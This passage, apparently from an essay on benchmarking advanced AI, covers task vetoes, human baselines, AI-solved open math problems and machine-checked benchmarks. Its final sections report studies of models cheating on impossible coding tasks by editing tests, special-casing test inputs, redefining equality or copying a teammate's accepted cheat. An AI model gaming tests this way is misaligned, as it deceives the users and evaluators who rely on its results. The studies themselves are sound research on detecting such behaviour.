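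In *How to benchmark AGI*, Seferis (2024) proposes the Adversarial Game and calls it "complete", meaning that a system is an artificial general intelligence if and only if it can consistently win against human players. The abstract does not specify which tasks a player may set, or whether impossible ones are against the rules. The result requires some rule against them, because if a human player could avoid defeat by asking for something nobody can do, no system would consistently win, even one that can do everything people can.

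A solve-first rule would close that gap but leave two others. A human player could still use private knowledge, such as the name of a childhood neighbour, unless the rules limited tasks to what an outsider could work out. And a system that exactly matched its opponents would presumably win only about half of the decided games, so winning consistently is a higher standard than human parity.

### How the alternatives compare with a veto

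The table sets the four methods beside an expert's unaided veto.

| Method | Cost | Speed | How someone could game it | Where opinion enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert veto | Low, since one expert reads the task | Minutes for a short task | Appoint a sympathetic referee | In every ruling |
| A person takes the same test | High for professional work | As slow as the task | Choose an unusually strong or weak person | In choosing the person and judging the work |
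| Pay for fair tasks | About 56 cents per puzzle in *WinoGAViL* | Minutes, if solvers are available | Repeat a known quirk of the model | In setting the success rate that earns the pay |
| Discount in the score | About ten human answers per question for AdvQA | Only after people and models have answered | Recruit people who widen the gap | In the choice of formula and participants |
| Solve the task first | The setter's time, plus a test-solver's | Before the system starts | Use a secret or a trapdoor | Very little, if a program can check the solution |

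An expert veto is the cheapest method for long tasks, but it depends the most on opinion. The alternatives depend less on opinion because they have people do the tasks, so they cost more as tasks get longer. Paying three people to solve a two-minute puzzle costs very little, but for a week-long engineering task, the setter's own solution may be the only evidence anyone can afford.

Requiring the evaluator to solve the task first is the easiest method to combine with a referee, because each catches problems the other can miss. A referee can easily miss a contradiction in a request with many constraints, but the evaluator's solution shows that there is none. The referee can then concentrate on whether the solution depended on a secret and whether the reference group could have found it. An evaluator who cannot solve the task could submit someone else's solution, so the rule need not limit the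 test to what the evaluator can do.

Paying evaluators also combines well with a referee, as long as the payment depends on solvers' results and not on the referee's approval. Evaluators paid for every task the referee let through would soon learn what that referee likes. Discounting suits disputed tasks that the referee declines to settle, because they can stay in the test at reduced weight while more people attempt them.

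The referee has the least to do when a person takes the whole test alongside the system, but this is too expensive for routine use. It is cheaper to bring in the person only when the system fails a task and the referee is unsure whether the task is fair. In a test with 100 day-long tasks, if the system fails ten and the referee doubts four of those, the professional would work four days instead of 100.

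## Tests of abilities that no human has

In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that he found it using the model Claude Fable 5. OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of a prize problem. On 24 November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. The solutions are a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming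 and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

A referee who vetoed every task that no human had done would have vetoed both optimization tasks on 23 November. The veto would have been correct in a test of human parity, because failing a task that no human has done does not put a system below human level. But without those tasks, the test would have given the same score to a system that can solve such problems and to one that can only match people.

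An open problem may also be one that people could have solved without much trouble, so a referee can't tell how hard a problem is just from the fact that it is open. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom collects on a website. AI systems have solved a number of them. Many of those were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques, but others, such as the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of numerous papers.

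### Puzzles that only models solved

Smaller tasks can also seem beyond people. Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *CREATE*, gave picture puzzles to 25 people and 11 models. Each puzzle shows three photographs, and the solver must find a concept that links them. For example, the answer for a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver is "cocktail", because all three are also names of drinks. Five people tried each of 80 puzzles, with up to three guesses. Models solved nine puzzles that none of the five people solved, while people solved 26 that no model did.

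The nine puzzles are weak evidence of a superhuman ability. Participants solved 22.8% of the puzzles they tried. If every attempt had that chance of success, all five people would fail on about 22 of the 80 puzzles, close to the actual 24. In one of the nine, the pictures stood for "hook", "cross" and "jab", and Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Boxing punches". The participants' guesses included "sewing" and "fishing", but a boxing fan might well have solved it.

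*HumanVQA*, the study of how viewing conditions affect human baselines, has a similar result. On 18 of its 960 items, eleven strong models all answered correctly but at most half of the participants did, even when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Each item had two options, so people did no better than guessing on these 18. But nine of them came from V\*, whose details may have been too small for the display, and people who could zoom in might have found them easily.

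### Whether an answer can be checked

These cases show how easily a referee can mistake a small sample or a poor display for a human limit. The referee still has to look for that limit in a human-parity test. But when a test measures how far a system's abilities reach, vetoing tasks because no human can do them only removes those where success would be most impressive.

The objection is that without this limit, the evaluator can again ask for anything, and we learn nothing from a failure. A system that cannot prove a famous conjecture has done no worse than the mathematicians who have tried, and the conjecture may be false.

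One reply is that the referee should certify that an answer can be checked, not that a person could produce it. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, is that a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial map if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. Nobody had found a counterexample in 87 years, but a student with a computer algebra program could check one by multiplying out the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place.

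The reply answers only part of the objection, because a referee may be able to check answers to a task that has no solution. When people can do a task, the referee knows that a solution exists and that somebody can recognise one.

Benchmarks built from unsolved problems show how much this matters. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, which uses three kinds of problem that a computer can check:

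- finding an exact formula for a number already known to many digits;
- constructing something better than the best known example;
- finding an object with specified properties that nobody has found before.

Each of the 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems also calls for an object that a program can test. If no such object exists, no system can solve the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate from the benchmark that 10% to 40% of its problems, or 5 to 20 of the 50, are unsolvable. If so, a perfect system would score between 60% and 90%, and a system that scored 30% would have solved between a third and a half of the solvable problems.

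### What a machine-checked proof settles

Adamczewski and Bloom avoid most of this uncertainty by asking for proofs. Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 open conjectures, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and the system must prove either the conjecture or its negation. A false conjecture is therefore still a solvable task, but one that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove is not.

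The system submits its proof as a Lean file. A separate program checks that the file proves exactly the conjecture in the benchmark, with no altered definitions and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It then uses Lean's kernel, the core program that applies the rules of logic, to check every step. Nobody has to understand the proof or trust the system that wrote it, so a referee's opinion of what people can do is irrelevant to whether the proof is correct.

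In the first results, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%) with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem. Four other systems settled none within the same budget, so their scores cannot rank them against each other. A score of zero doesn't show that a system lacked the mathematical ideas, because the system may have found a correct argument and run out of money while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument relied on standard results that Lean's library lacks.

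Tests can also make failures informative by including problems that somebody has already solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) combines 110 problems that have a known solution with 90 that are still open. An AI that fails one of the 110 has failed at something possible, though a success might come from having seen the published solution. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom contrast with their own, used problems that its contributors had solved but never published. In its second round, four AI systems produced at least one passing solution to seven of the ten problems.

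| Benchmark | How someone checks an answer | Does every task have a solution? |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | A program tests a number or an object | Not necessarily |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | A program written for each problem | Probably not, for 10% to 40% of problems |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Lean checks a proof or disproof | Yes, unless the axioms cannot settle the conjecture |
| First Proof | Experts read a written proof | Yes, the contributors had solved them all |

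The referee can also make mistakes when certifying that an answer can be checked. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* describes a collection of 1,642 open conjectures written in Lean, along with thousands of solved problems and supporting statements. Its contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. Attempts to formalise one Erdős problem showed that the original question lacked several necessary conditions. A system could "solve" a badly translated conjecture by exploiting a case that the conjecture's author did not mean to include.

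People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the collection. They resemble Riedl's referee, but they judge the meaning of a statement rather than human ability. They can also do this before anyone knows the answer. When mathematicians announced the Jacobian counterexample, people could compare its formal proof with a statement already in the collection, so nobody could adjust the question to fit the result.

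### Tasks without such a check

Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a check this decisive, and even mathematicians must often rely on judgement. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) selected 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, favouring those whose solutions experts could check fairly objectively, for example by inspecting the decisive steps of a proof. First Proof needed thirty expert referees to review 39 written solutions, with two or three assigned to each. The referees could ask for revisions and consider whether a proof was original, which a program such as Lean cannot do. But their judgements were partly subjective, and referees must write new reports for every new system.

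Creative tasks are even harder to judge. Suppose an evaluator asks an AI for a 100,000-word novel without the letters *e* or *t*. A program can check for the letters, but only readers can decide whether the result is a novel, and they may disagree. If the evaluator instead asks for a novel better than any yet published, even a large panel of readers could not settle whether the AI had succeeded.

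Results on practical tasks often take a long time to judge. A clinical trial can show whether a new drug works, but it may take years. A plan to revive a city's economy can be tried only once in the same circumstances, so if the city prospers, nobody can be sure the plan was the reason.

In mathematics, where checking an answer is easy and conclusive, a referee can certify that the answer can be checked instead of certifying that a human could do the task. Novels and economic plans can't be checked this way, so the referee would have to veto most of the interesting tasks. An evaluator could instead ask judges which of two systems did better work on the same request. The judges wouldn't need to know how good the best possible answer would be, but their comparison cannot show whether either system has gone beyond what people can do.

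### Impossible tasks used on purpose

An impossible task reveals little about a system's ability, but it can reveal whether the system is honest, because a system can pass only by cheating.

OpenAI reasoned similarly when it took GPT-5.2's 31 successes on almost impossible SWE-bench Verified tasks as a sign that answers had leaked. It then had GPT-5 question three models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see how much they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the problem and the original fix, including the line numbers.

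A pass is stronger evidence of a leak when the task is closer to impossible without the answer. Suppose a model that has seen the answer passes 60% of the time, and a model that has not seen it passes 2% of the time by guessing what the hidden tests require. One pass then multiplies the odds of a leak by 30. If the referee has misjudged the task and models that have not seen the answer pass 30% of the time, one pass only doubles the odds.

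*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems. A language model changed the tests to contradict the instructions, so that no system could pass them while following the instructions. In one task, the system must write a program that counts the numbers in a given range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with divisibility by 3, the correct answer is two (12 and 18), but the altered test requires three. In other tasks, an added test demands a different result from an existing test, so no consistent program can pass both.

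The models could see and edit the tests, but their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any contradiction. A model that follows these instructions therefore scores zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value, it passed 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call. GPT-5 sometimes redefined equality so that a comparison would be true whatever the values were.

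The instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting models end the attempt by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. A model's cheating rate therefore applies only to the instructions under which it was measured.

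### Why the finding of impossibility matters

A referee who finds that a task is impossible should veto it in a capability test but keep it in a test for cheating, where a pass on an impossible task is evidence that the model cheated. If 5% of the supposedly impossible tasks were possible, an honest model that could solve them would appear to cheat on 5% of the tasks.

Zhong and colleagues therefore tested each altered SWE-bench task with the original human repair and with a repair that changed nothing, both of which should fail. At least one repair passed in 8.8% of the tasks with one altered value and 3.4% of the tasks with contradictory tests, so they removed those tasks. They did not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

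The check shows only that one correct repair fails. Another might pass if the description is vague, as OpenAI found in some SWE-bench tasks, because the altered value could still fit a reasonable reading of it. A second experiment suggests that this is rare. Zhong and colleagues hid the tests so that models could not tailor their code to them, and almost no attempts passed.

A task meant to catch cheating must also be possible to pass by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the same benchmark to study how training affects misbehaviour, excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the alterations had broken the test files. Some files would not compile. If none of the 66 tasks could be passed, GPT-5's 54% on contradictory tests would become about 67% of the working ones. A model that repaired the file while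 cheating could still pass, so the correction is probably smaller.

Newer models have given very different results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate's cheating had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These rates cannot be compared directly with those from 2025 because Vaid used a new prompt and new tools.

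Vaid also had AI readers examine the code that an automatic detector had flagged. In the first experiment, they confirmed only 78% of the flagged submissions as cheating. For example, they counted as honest a general formula that happened to fit the tests. At a cheating rate as low as 7%, even a few wrongly flagged submissions would matter.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but later evidence is mixed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its own evaluation. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that cheating on coding benchmarks generally rose from one generation of models to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

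An obviously impossible task has a further weakness as a test of honesty, because the model may not know what the user wants. A programmer who finds a wrong test might reasonably correct it and tell the user. ImpossibleBench's instructions forbid this, but a model that openly repairs the test has still done something less serious than one that hides a trick in its code. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and uses tasks that look possible. In one, a model has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, while the image's metadata points to a file with the answer. Cheating rates, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

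This design is closer to ordinary work, and it can catch a model that cheats because a task is hard. Passing a task that is certain to be impossible is evidence of cheating, but here a correct answer doesn't prove it, since the model might have recognised the place. The researchers therefore had to define cheating separately for each kind of task and then examine what the model did, usually with another AI model as the judge.
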